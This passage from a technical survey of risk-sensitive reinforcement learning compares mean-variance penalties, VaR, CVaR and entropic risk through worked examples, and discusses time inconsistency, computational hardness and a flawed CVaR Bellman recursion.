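$$\begin{pmatrix} \sigma^2(\text{working}) \\ \sigma^2(\text{worn}) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.271 & -0.081 \\ -0.648 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.15 \\ 9.82 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.33 \\ 12.63 \end{pmatrix}.$$

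A worn machine has a somewhat lower value than a working one but nearly three times the variance. Of the variance of 4.33 at the working state, 3.64 comes from later steps out of the worn state, where the machine either recovers or fails.

Tamar and colleagues derive a similar formula for undiscounted episodes that end at a random time. They replace $\gamma^2\mathbf{T}_\pi$ with the transition matrix after zeroing the terminal state's column. The inverse still exists because every episode eventually ends.

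Ma and Yu (2019) note in *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping* that many methods assume a fixed reward for each state, so users often replace a random reward with its mean. This leaves the expected return unchanged but distorts its variance. For example, if a step gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, replacing it with 1 removes a variance of 1. Ma and Yu instead turn each combination of state, action, next state and reward into a separate state, which preserves the whole distribution of rewards. With 100 states, 4 actions and 5 possible rewards, this can produce 200,000 states, so they also show which of the new states can safely be merged.

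### Penalty, cap and ratio

Designers state the trade-off between mean and variance in three main forms:

$$\max_\pi\; J - \lambda V, \qquad\quad \max_\pi\; J \;\text{ subject to }\; V \le b, \qquad\quad \max_\pi\; \frac{J}{\sqrt{V}} .$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ depends on the units of reward. If the operator in the two-route example counted rewards in cents instead of dollars, the means would grow by a factor of 100 and the variances by a factor of 10,000, so the switch to the long route would happen at $\lambda = 0.0015$ instead of $0.15$.

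A cap on the variance is easier to state than a penalty, but Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it can make randomising worthwhile. If the operator sets $b = 4$, the short route's variance exceeds the cap and the long route's is well below it. The best policy then chooses between them at random before each trip, taking the short route about 40 per cent of the time, which brings the variance to exactly 4. Few operators would want to choose at random which passengers face the more dangerous road. The penalised form never requires this, because a mixture of two policies has at least the average of their variances, so it never scores higher than the better of the two.

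The ratio of mean to standard deviation is the Sharpe ratio, which investment funds commonly report. When a return is either $c$ or 0, and is 0 with probability $p$, the ratio is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. The short route scores 3.16 and the long route 9.95. Because $c$ cancels out, the long route would still score higher if its reward were one cent. For such returns, maximising the Sharpe ratio minimises the failure probability, however much reward is given up.

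### A policy gradient with a variance term

The matrix formula requires known dynamics and a manageable number of states. Otherwise, an agent has to estimate from sampled episodes how changing its policy would affect the mean and variance. Tamar and colleagues showed how to do this for a policy $\pi_\theta$ that chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend smoothly on parameters $\theta$.

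For each episode, let

$$z = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) .$$

Moving $\theta$ in the direction of $z$ makes the actions of that episode more likely. Weighting $z$ by the return and averaging over episodes gives the gradient of the mean, $\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[Gz]$. Since $V = \mathbb{E}[G^2] - J^2$, the gradient of the variance is

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}[G^2 z] - 2J\,\nabla J .$$

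The first term is an average over episodes, so a single episode gives an unbiased estimate of it. The squared mean is harder to estimate because its gradient is a product of two averages. If the agent used the same episode for both, it would estimate $J$ by $G$ and $\nabla J$ by $Gz$, and their product would be $G^2z$. The estimate of the whole gradient would then average $-\mathbb{E}[G^2z]$, so an agent trying to reduce its variance would instead increase the mean square of its return. Double sampling avoids this problem by using two independent episodes, one for each factor.

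Tamar and colleagues use running estimates of the mean and variance instead, written $\tilde J$ and $\tilde V$. They treat the capped form of the problem and penalise only variance above the cap, through $g(x) = \max(0,x)^2$. After episode $k$, with return $G_k$, the algorithm makes three updates:

$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde J &\leftarrow \tilde J + \alpha_k\,(G_k - \tilde J),\\
\tilde V &\leftarrow \tilde V + \alpha_k\,(G_k^2 - \tilde J^2 - \tilde V),\\
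\theta &\leftarrow \theta + \beta_k\,\big[G_k - \lambda\, g'(\tilde V - b)\,(G_k^2 - 2\tilde J G_k)\big]\,z_k .
\end{aligned}$$

Both step sizes shrink over time, but $\beta_k$ shrinks faster, so $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ tends to zero. Eventually the policy changes so slowly that the running estimates can settle close to the true mean and variance of its return before it changes much. When $\tilde J$ is close to $J$, the average of $(G_k^2 - 2\tilde J G_k)z_k$ is close to $\nabla V$, and each update needs only one episode. The paper proves that the algorithm converges with probability one to a local optimum of the penalised objective, under smoothness conditions and the assumption that the system keeps returning to its starting state under every policy. An agent that can fail must therefore be reset after every failure.

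In the paper's experiment, an investor starts with all funds in a safe asset that can be sold at any time. At each step, the investor may move a fixed fraction of the funds into an asset with a varying interest rate. That money is locked up for a set number of steps, and the borrower may default. The policy trained only for the mean was risky and gained more than the policy trained with a variance cap of 20. The policy trained for the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the risky asset, and Tamar and colleagues suggest that other risk measures might be more prudent. The test shows that the algorithm can respond to variance in a simple model, where the investor loses money in a default but can keep investing.

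A local optimum may be far from the best policy, and the two-route example has two local optima. At $\lambda = 0.16$, the long route scores 7.82 and the short route 7.77. A gradient method on $J - \lambda V$ that starts out taking the short route on more than 61 per cent of trips will move towards taking it every time. Mixing the routes adds variance because their means differ, so from that starting point a small step towards the long route lowers the score.

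### Why planning backwards fails

Dynamic programming computes the best action at each step, working backwards from the last. This works when the problem satisfies Bellman's principle of optimality, which means that from any state an optimal plan reaches, the rest of the plan is also optimal. The mean-variance criterion violates this principle. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance small.

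Suppose a vehicle has a one-in-ten chance of receiving a bonus of 10 at the end of its route, independently of everything else, and can give back any part of it. If it plans to keep $k$, the bonus adds $0.1k$ to the mean return and $0.09k^2$ to the variance. At $\lambda = 0.15$, this contributes $0.1k - 0.0135k^2$ to the score, which is highest at $k = 3.70$. The best plan is to give back 6.30 whenever the bonus arrives. Keeping all 10 would contribute $-0.35$, which is worse than having no chance of a bonus.

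Once the bonus has arrived, however, it is no longer uncertain, so the same criterion applied from then on favours keeping all of it. An agent that replans at each step will therefore abandon the plan that was best at the start, a problem called time inconsistency. The designer must either hold the agent to the original plan, which makes it discard money, or let it replan and accept a worse score as measured from the start.

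The variance recursion does not help, because it only evaluates a fixed policy. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, explain that variance satisfies a Bellman equation but lacks the monotonicity that dynamic programming needs. Improving a successor state never makes the state before it worse under an ordinary value function, but it can when the objective combines mean and variance. Keeping the whole bonus raises the mean return from the state where the bonus arrives and adds no variance there, but it widens the gap in mean return between that state and the state without a bonus, so $h$ increases at the state before them.

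Even when the dynamics are known, Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the optimisation is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved it in time polynomial in the length of the input would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems that have no known ones. Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of positive integers into two groups with equal sums. Given integers $r_1, \dots, r_n$, they construct an MDP in which the episode ends at once with probability one half, for a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through $n$ states, and in state $i$ it chooses a reward of either $r_i$ or $-r_i$. The return has zero variance only if the chosen rewards also add up to 0, which requires an equal split. This is possible for 3, 5 and 8, by choosing $+3$, $+5$ and $-8$, but not for 3, 5 and 9. A fast way to tell whether an MDP has a policy with zero variance would therefore also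 solve the splitting problem quickly.

This proof of hardness relies on large numbers. If all rewards are integers of modest size, a planner can include the reward accumulated so far in the state and list every possible total. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this to approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance in time that grows polynomially with the size of the largest reward. Their method uses linear programming, which applies because the mean and the mean square of the return are both linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. For policies that see only the time and the current state, they prove that the problem remains NP-hard even when the numbers are small.

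### What newer algorithms can solve

Some restrictions make the problem tractable. Xia shows that if, from any given state, all the policies being compared have the same mean return, the variance can be minimised by ordinary policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The agent can then choose its action in each state independently, because no choice changes the means. This method can break ties between policies with equal expected return, but it doesn't let the agent give up some expected return for safety.

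Two later algorithms use the fact that the variance is the smallest mean squared distance from any fixed number:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \min_y \mathbb{E}\big[(G-y)^2\big].$$

The expected squared difference $\mathbb{E}[(G-y)^2]$ is smallest at $y = \mathbb{E}[G]$, where it equals the variance. For a fixed $y$, called the pseudo mean, the agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[G - \lambda(G-y)^2]$. This is an expected utility, so dynamic programming can handle it once the state includes the reward so far. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, alternate between finding the best policy for the current $y$ and setting $y$ to that policy's mean return. The score improves until the process settles at a local optimum. They guarantee a global optimum if states and actions form convex sets of real numbers and the transitions and rewards are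 linear in both.

Portfolio selection meets these conditions. In a four-period test with three risky assets, the algorithm reached the known best score of 5.776 from all five starting points. It also found the global optimum in a queueing problem, but only local optima in an inventory problem. A crash is a sudden jump to an absorbing state, which is hard to reconcile with linear transitions, and the method can get stuck in the two-route example. At $\lambda = 0.16$, an operator who starts with the short route sets $y = 9.09$. With that $y$, the long route scores only 7.60 because its returns of 8 are far below 9.09, so the operator stays with the short route, which scores 7.77. For any $\lambda$ between 0.13 and 0.187, the algorithm keeps whichever route it starts with.

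Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, do guarantee a global optimum, but they penalise the long-run variance of the single-step reward in a system that runs forever, rather than the variance of the return. Each solution for one value of $y$ lets them discard a whole interval of candidate means, and they continue until none are left. In the worst case, the number of rounds is about twice the number of policies. On an inventory problem with 120 policies, the algorithm took six rounds and found a cost of 4.50, where a local method could stop at 5.38 or 6.38. The guarantee requires that every policy lead to a single long-run pattern of behaviour. If every policy eventually reaches the same permanent failure state, all policies have the same long-run mean and variance, so the method is of little use for choosing between them.

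*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) starts from $J - \lambda V$ but, instead of optimising it exactly, subtracts a clipped estimate of the spread in every Bellman update. For discount factors below 1, this update is a contraction (repeating it brings any two estimates closer together) and has a unique solution. That solution may not maximise $J - \lambda V$, because the penalties at each step do not generally sum to the variance of the return.

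*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) smoothly reweights the whole distribution of returns instead of subtracting a penalty, so that learning relies less on high-variance targets. The method had a higher success rate than nine other objectives, including mean-variance and the Sharpe ratio, on two tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze. On one of these tasks, maximising expected return succeeded in 38 per cent of runs, and an objective based on the worst outcomes succeeded in 54 per cent. The aim was to learn reliably from recorded data, and success meant reaching the goal, so the results provide little evidence about how to avoid a rare disaster.

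### Other measures of spread

Many of these difficulties arise because the variance applies to the total return, which is known only at the end of an episode. In 2020 Bisi and colleagues proposed penalising the variance of the per-step reward, $V_R$, taken over all the steps of an episode. With discounting, the return variance satisfies $V \le V_R/(1-\gamma)^2$, so reducing $V_R$ lowers this limit. Penalising $V_R$ also turns the task into something close to ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of $r - \lambda(r - \bar r)^2$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward per step.

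The bound can be very loose. Luo and colleagues describe a maze in which each move gives a reward of $-1$ and reaching the goal gives a fixed positive reward. Nothing is random on the safe path, so the return variance is zero, but the per-step variance is 10 when the goal reward is 10 and about 36 when it is 20, because the goal reward differs from the reward for a move. The penalty can even discourage the agent from reaching the goal. A later version of the method, by Zhang and colleagues, replaces each reward with $r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda r y$, where $y$ is the current average reward. Early in training $y$ is close to $-1$, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ a goal reward of 20 becomes $-24$. In the experiments, this method found the safe path when the goal reward was 20 and failed when it was 40.

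*Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in a trading problem. A trader has five days to sell a million shares, and large sales depress the price. A very cautious trader should sell everything at once to avoid market movements. Under the per-step variance penalty, selling at once was never the best policy, however high the penalty, because it puts the whole loss into the first day and makes the daily results uneven. Cacciamani and colleagues therefore compare each reward with the mean for its own time step. An uneven but fully predictable series of rewards then has no penalty, and the most cautious trader does sell at once.

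Cacciamani and colleagues also tried the new measure on a grid with failure cells. The reward is −1 for each move, 35 for reaching the goal and −35 for entering a failure cell. The agent moves at random 8 per cent of the time, and an episode lasts at most 35 steps. With a small penalty, the agent took a short path to the goal. With a moderate one, it still went through a narrow corridor between failure cells, then waited for a couple of moves before entering the goal, apparently to make the time of the reward more predictable. With a large penalty, it headed straight for a failure cell, because wandering safely near the edge would have given a return of about −35 anyway and failing immediately had a more predictable result. The researchers consider this reasonable given the rewards. If the failure cell represented a death, however, this would be the worst policy available, and it would have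 resulted from increasing a penalty meant to make the agent more cautious.

The problem arises partly because any variance penalty treats unexpected gains like unexpected losses. Cacciamani and colleagues define a monotone version of the mean-variance score, which an additional gain never lowers. It equals the best mean-variance score the agent could reach by discarding some of its gains, but the agent does not have to discard anything. In the bonus example, an agent that kept all 10 would receive the same score as one that gave back 6.30.

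Luo and colleagues replace variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between two independent returns $G_1$ and $G_2$:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|G_1 - G_2| .$$

Variance is half the average squared distance between two independent returns. $D$ leaves out the square, so it grows in proportion to the rewards, and the weight $\lambda$ no longer depends on their units. To estimate the gradient, the algorithm collects a batch of episodes, sorts them by return and weights each one by its place in the order and the gaps between returns. Each update therefore needs a whole batch, usually of 10 to 50 episodes in the tests.

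Those tests favoured the Gini deviation, especially when rewards were large. In a simulated moon landing, Luo and colleagues added a very noisy reward for landing on the right-hand side. Four variance-based methods failed to learn to land reliably. The Gini method achieved a return close to that of a risk-neutral method and landed more often on the left. Its advantage was smaller in simulated robot tasks, where one per-step variance method also learned to stay out of noisy regions. In all of these tests, the risk was a random reward added to the task, so the results show that the method can avoid noise but not how well it avoids rare failures.

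With the Gini deviation and $\lambda = 1$, the objective $J - D$ is the expected return of the worse of two independent runs, because the smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the difference between them. In the two-route example this is 8.26 for the short route and 7.84 for the long one, so the agent still takes the short route. It switches only at $\lambda \approx 1.57$. With a weight that high, the agent would again discard gains. A one-in-ten chance of a bonus of 10 adds 1 to the mean and 0.9 to the Gini deviation, so the agent would do best to give the whole bonus back.

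## Protecting against the worst outcomes

A designer who fears failure can choose a criterion that depends mainly on the worst returns, rather than one that penalises all variation, including unusually high returns. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, report a consensus that any risk measure should be monotone, meaning that improving some outcomes without worsening others never counts against a policy. Value at risk, conditional value at risk and entropic risk are monotone, but the mean-variance criterion is not.

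### Value at risk and CVaR

The value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the return at the edge of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, or formally the smallest $x$ with $P(G \le x) \ge \alpha$. In the two-route example, the VaR at 5 per cent is 0 for the short route, which fails about 9 per cent of the time, and 8 for the long one, which fails 1 per cent of the time. VaR's weakness is that it ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the edge are. The long route's VaR would still be 8 if a failure there carried a penalty of a million.

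Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. On the long route, the worst 5 per cent consists of the 1 per cent of trips that fail and another 4 per cent that arrive, so the CVaR is $(0.01 \times 0 + 0.04 \times 8)/0.05 = 6.4$. On the short route, failures alone fill the worst 5 per cent, and the CVaR is 0. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, note that banking regulators have adopted such measures as their standard, and give two equivalent formulas for CVaR:

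$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \;=\; \max_z\Big\{z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-G)_+\big]\Big\} \;=\; \min_{\xi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}[\xi G] \;:\; 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1\Big\}.$$

In the first formula, $z$ is a target and $(z-G)_+$ is how far the return falls short of it, or 0 if the return reaches it. For the long route, the best target is 8. The mean shortfall is then 0.08, and $8 - 20 \times 0.08$ is again 6.4.

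The second formula, called the dual form, describes an imaginary adversary who may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. When $\alpha$ is 5 per cent, the limit is a factor of 20. The adversary can then raise the long route's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.20, which leaves an expected return of $8 \times 0.8 = 6.4$. On the short route, the adversary can make failure certain.

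When a return is either $c$ or 0, and is 0 with probability $p$, the CVaR is $c(1 - p/\alpha)$ if $p < \alpha$ and 0 otherwise. The operator therefore prefers the long route when $\alpha$ is between 0.01 and about 0.41, and the short route when it is higher. At $\alpha = 0.01$ both routes score 0, as would a route that always failed. A designer who keeps lowering $\alpha$ to be more careful will therefore eventually be unable to use CVaR to distinguish a fairly safe policy from a hopeless one. A common variant adds a share of the mean return to the CVaR, but at $\alpha = 0.01$ this would break the tie in favour of the short route.

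The CVaR level must therefore be higher than the failure probability of the policies worth considering, which may be impossible where dead ends are common. Like the variance of the total return, the CVaR of the total return does not separate risk due to chance from risk due to lack of knowledge.

### Entropic risk

Entropic risk comes from an exponential utility. It is the certain return that a person with this utility would find exactly as good as the gamble:

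$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) = -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta > 0 .$$

As $\beta$ approaches 0 this becomes the mean, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the worst possible return. (Some papers include the minus sign in the parameter, so $\beta = 1$ here is $-1$ in their notation.) With $\beta = 1$, the short route scores $-\log(\tfrac{1}{11} + \tfrac{10}{11}e^{-10}) \approx 2.4$ and the long route scores $-\log(0.01 + 0.99\,e^{-8}) \approx 4.6$. Failing with certainty scores 0.

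| Criterion | Short route | Long route | Certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 0 | 6.4 | 0 |
| CVaR at 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 1$ | 2.4 | 4.6 | 0 |

For small $\beta$, expanding the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) \approx \mathbb{E}[G] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(G),$$

which is the mean-variance criterion with $\lambda = \beta/2$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the approximation and the exact value for the short route are both 9.05. At $\beta = 1$, the approximation gives 4.96 for the short route and 7.60 for the long one, far above the true 2.4 and 4.6, because it leaves out the terms that depend on how lopsided the distribution is. The operator switches to the long route at $\beta \approx 0.19$, whereas the approximation puts the switch at 0.31.

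A large $\beta$ also limits how much a reward can offset the risk of failure. If a failure returns 0 and has probability $p$, the entropic risk cannot exceed $-\log(p)/\beta$, however large the reward for arriving safely. At $\beta = 1$ this ceiling is 2.40 for the short route and 4.61 for the long one, so no reward at the end of the short route could make the operator take it. Like the variance weight, $\beta$ depends on the units of reward.

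### Static and dynamic risk

In a problem with several steps, a designer can apply a risk measure once, to the whole return, or again at every step. The first choice gives static risk and the second dynamic risk, which many papers call nested. A dynamic measure has the form

$$\rho\big(R_0 + \rho(R_1 + \rho(R_2 + \cdots))\big),$$

where each inner $\rho$ judges what may still happen from the state the agent has reached.

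Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, use a small example to show the difference between applying CVaR once from the start and reapplying it at a later state. An agent's first move earns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a state B. In B the agent can accept a certain 0, or gamble on winning 1 with probability 0.9 and losing 2 with probability 0.1. From the start, the plan to gamble has the better CVaR at 10 per cent, because the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the episodes that reach B, and their average is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.7$, against 0 for the plan to play safe. But if the agent reapplies the 10 per cent level in B, the gamble has a CVaR of $-2$ and the safe choice has 0, so the agent abandons its plan.

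This is the same time inconsistency as under the mean-variance criterion. To get the 0.7, the agent has to judge the gamble in B by its average, at level 1 instead of 0.1, because arriving in B was already the bad outcome it was guarding against. Many people would find it odd for a cautious agent to become indifferent to risk just when things have gone wrong. A static criterion requires this because it evaluates the distribution of returns over all episodes.

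Dynamic CVaR avoids the conflict. Coache and Jaimungal call a risk measure time-consistent if, whenever two plans are identical up to some later time and one is at least as good from then on, that plan is also at least as good now. A nested measure satisfies this and has a Bellman equation in the original states. In the example, the agent plans from the beginning to choose the safe option in B, and does so when it gets there.

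However, dynamic CVaR exaggerates the risk of unlikely sequences of events. Suppose that a disaster requires three mishaps in a row, each with probability 0.1. Dynamic CVaR at 10 per cent treats each mishap as certain once the agent reaches the point where it could happen, and so scores the plan as if the disaster were sure to happen, although its probability is one in a thousand. In a longer version of their example, Gagne and Dayan find that an agent using dynamic CVaR accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

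Su (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, calls nested CVaR an inaccurate and hard-to-interpret substitute for static CVaR, and adds that nested CVaR can be unbounded without discounting. For example, if each step carries a penalty of 1 and the task continues with probability 0.1, an average episode lasts 1.1 steps. But nested CVaR at 10 per cent counts only the worst 10 per cent of outcomes at each step, which are the ones where the task continues, so the total penalty is infinite.

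Dynamic risk measures do have computational benefits. *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs* (Wang and Delage, 2025) gives planning and Q-learning algorithms that provably converge for a broad class of these measures in tasks that run forever. (Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, without a model.) The convergence condition excludes problems with two separate absorbing states, such as a goal and a failure state, so the guarantees do not cover episodes that end in success or failure.

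### The running risk level

For several years researchers thought they had a simple exact method for static CVaR. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed adding one number to the state, a running risk level $y$ that starts at $\alpha$. Written for rewards, their Bellman equation is

$$V(s,y) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\xi}\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s',\,y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big],$$

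where $\xi$ lies between 0 and $1/y$ and averages to one. At every step the adversary of the dual form multiplies the probability of each next state by $\xi(s')$, and the risk level in that state changes by the same factor. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the adversary multiplies the chance of reaching B by ten, which moves the level from 0.1 to 1 and leaves nothing to distort the gamble with. Chow and colleagues describe this as a budget. The adversary's factors along any one path may multiply to at most $1/\alpha$, so the worst cannot happen at every step, as it does under dynamic risk.

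The experiment compared a risk-neutral policy with one that minimised CVaR at the 11 per cent level, on a grid of 3,312 states with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, hitting an obstacle cost 40 and ended the mission, and one move in twenty went in a random direction. Both policies were planned on the original map, then run on maps where each obstacle had an even chance of shifting to a neighbouring cell. In 400 runs, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the average cost was 18.9 for the CVaR policy and 18.1 for the risk-neutral one.

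Hau and colleagues showed eight years later that the Bellman equation can give the wrong answer. In their counterexample, an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The second state always gives a reward of 10. The aim is to maximize CVaR at level 0.5.

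The agent has only two deterministic policies, and randomising between them does not help. If it always takes the certain 0, the worst half of episodes are those that start in the first state, and the CVaR is 0. If it always gambles, the worst half consists of the 20 per cent of episodes that lose 50 and another 30 per cent that earn 10, so the CVaR is $(0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10)/0.5 = -14$. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

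The error comes from the order in which the agent and the adversary choose, so a finer grid of risk levels does not remove it. If the adversary puts weight $\zeta$ on the first state, the running level there also equals $\zeta$. At any level $y$ above 0.4, the gamble has a CVaR of $100 - 60/y$, which is positive once $y$ exceeds 0.6. The recursion lets the agent see $\zeta$ before it acts, so it takes the certain 0 when $\zeta$ is at most 0.6 and gambles when $\zeta$ is higher. Against such an agent, the adversary can do no better than $\zeta = 0.6$, which gives a value of $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$. A real agent must choose one action in the first state before any reweighting, and the adversary then picks the worst weight for that action. The two actions are tied at 0.6, and a program that broke the tie towards the gamble would report a value of 4 but return a policy whose value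 is $-14$.

The recursion does compute the right CVaR for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level. The failure counts from the obstacle grid came from simulation, so they still show that the cautious policy crashed far less often, but not that it was the best policy for its risk level. Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms that inherit the false claim of optimality, along with an application to motion planning for automated vehicles.

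Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain that the reported value is wrong when no assignment of risk levels to the states along the way can meet three conditions: the levels must lead from $\alpha$ to the worst-case weights on whole episodes, they must average out correctly at each step, and at each level the policy must choose the action that the episode contains. In Hau and colleagues' example, the agent takes the certain 0 because its level is 0.6. But the true worst half consists of all the episodes that start in the first state, which requires a level of 1 there, and at level 1 the policy would have gambled. No assignment meets all three conditions, so the recursion overstates the CVaR.

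They also prove that in some problems, no single policy based on the state and running risk level is optimal for every starting level. In a version of the example with three actions, the best actions for $\alpha = 0.25$, $0.5$ and $0.75$ are all different, but the running level in the state where the agent chooses is 0.5 in each case. VaR does not have this problem. Hau and colleagues prove a correct recursion for it that maximises over both the policy and the split of risk levels, so the order of the two choices does not matter.

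### Tracking the accumulated return

Static CVaR can be optimized exactly using the formula with the target $z$. The formula and the choice of policy are both maximizations, so a planner can fix $z$, find the policy with the smallest mean shortfall, and then search over $z$. As with the pseudo mean for the variance, dynamic programming can handle a fixed target once the state includes how much of the target remains. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) describes this method for fixed-length episodes. The agent subtracts each reward from a running budget, and backward induction finds a deterministic optimal policy. In Hau and colleagues' counterexample with $z = 10$, the mean shortfall is 5 for the certain 0 and 12 for the gamble, so the planner correctly rejects the gamble.

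Some tasks don't require even the budget. In *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), the agent decides only when to stop and then receives one reward, which depends on the time and the current state. For a fixed target, the shortfall doesn't depend on what happened earlier, so a rule based on the time and the current state is enough. The same reasoning applies to any task whose return depends only on the final state, such as a mission that either succeeds or fails.

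In longer tasks, the original version of this method (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) gives the agent no signal until the end. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) spreads the signal over the episode. If $b$ is the remaining target, the agent receives $b_+ - (b-r)_+$ at each step, the amount by which the reward $r$ reduces the shortfall. The target then becomes $(b-r)/\gamma$ to allow for discounting. With this change, repeated Bellman updates converge from any bounded starting guess, and one run of value iteration or Q-learning covers all risk levels, because the risk level affects only the starting target.

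Muni and colleagues round the target to a grid, which introduces an error of at most the grid spacing times $\gamma/((1-\gamma)\alpha)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ the multiplier is 9,900, so the guarantee is weak for rare outcomes unless the grid is very fine. In their test, a robot crossed terrain with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for each crater. At lower values of $\alpha$, it took longer routes with fewer craters. The robot could drive on after entering a crater, so the test did not include failures it could not recover from.

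### Dynamic programming with entropic risk

Entropic risk needs no extra variable when rewards are undiscounted, because the exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta(R+G')}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\;\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta G'} \mid s']\big].$$

Applying the measure once to the whole return therefore gives the same result as applying it again at every step. Su notes that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the return, only this one and the mean, its limiting case, have this property.

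Discounting the return also rescales the risk parameter, since $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(\gamma G) = \gamma\,\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma}(G)$. *RASR* (2022) shows that an exact recursion must therefore use $\beta\gamma^t$ at step $t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent's risk aversion falls to 37 per cent of its initial value after 100 steps, and the best policy keeps changing with time. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) instead holds $\beta$ fixed at every step. This guarantees an optimal policy that does not change with time, but it optimises a dynamic risk rather than the entropic risk of the discounted return.

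Problems with failure states often have no natural reason for discounting, because the episode ends anyway. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, show that a policy that does not change with time can optimise the entropic risk of the undiscounted total, provided that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a Q-learning rule and prove that it converges. Let $\delta = r + \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)$ be the surprise in one transition. Ordinary Q-learning changes the estimate $q(s,a)$ by $\eta\,\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The new rule changes it by

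$$\eta\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta\delta}\big).$$

With $\beta = 1$, a surprise of $\delta = +5$ raises the estimate by $0.99\,\eta$, and a surprise of $\delta = -5$ lowers it by $147\,\eta$. A single disaster can outweigh a long series of good results and make learning unstable. The algorithm therefore limits $\delta$ and sets the value to minus infinity if a surprise exceeds the limits.

That value can be genuine. If each step gives a reward of −1 and the task continues with probability 0.9, an episode lasts ten steps on average, but the entropic risk is minus infinity for any $\beta$ above 0.105. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) avoids this. It maximises $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) + \log(\alpha)/\beta$ over $\beta$, so a planner can find it by solving the entropic problem for several values of $\beta$. Su describes EVaR as a close approximation to CVaR, but it is much more pessimistic in the two-route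 example. At 5 per cent, it gives 0 for the short route and about 1.9 for the long one, compared with CVaR's 6.4 for the long route. In the dual form of EVaR, the adversary can raise the long route's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.77.

### Learning the tail from samples

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the return from each state and action, not just its mean. The underlying equation resembles Bellman's, except that the two sides are random quantities with the same distribution:

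$$G(s,a) \overset{d}{=} R + \gamma\,G(s',a').$$

Many algorithms store each distribution as a list of quantiles and adjust the quantiles after every transition. An agent can then compute each action's CVaR from its list and choose the action with the highest value. This is the agent that changed its plan in state B, and its static CVaR is 0, although 0.7 was achievable. Muni and colleagues cite a proof by Lim and Malik that such methods optimise neither static nor dynamic CVaR. The remedy is again to include the accumulated reward in the state, as Ávila Pires and colleagues do with their stock.

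A stored distribution can also leave out the failures. With 20 evenly spaced quantiles, each represents 5 per cent of episodes. The long route fails in only 1 per cent of episodes, so all 20 quantiles would equal 8.

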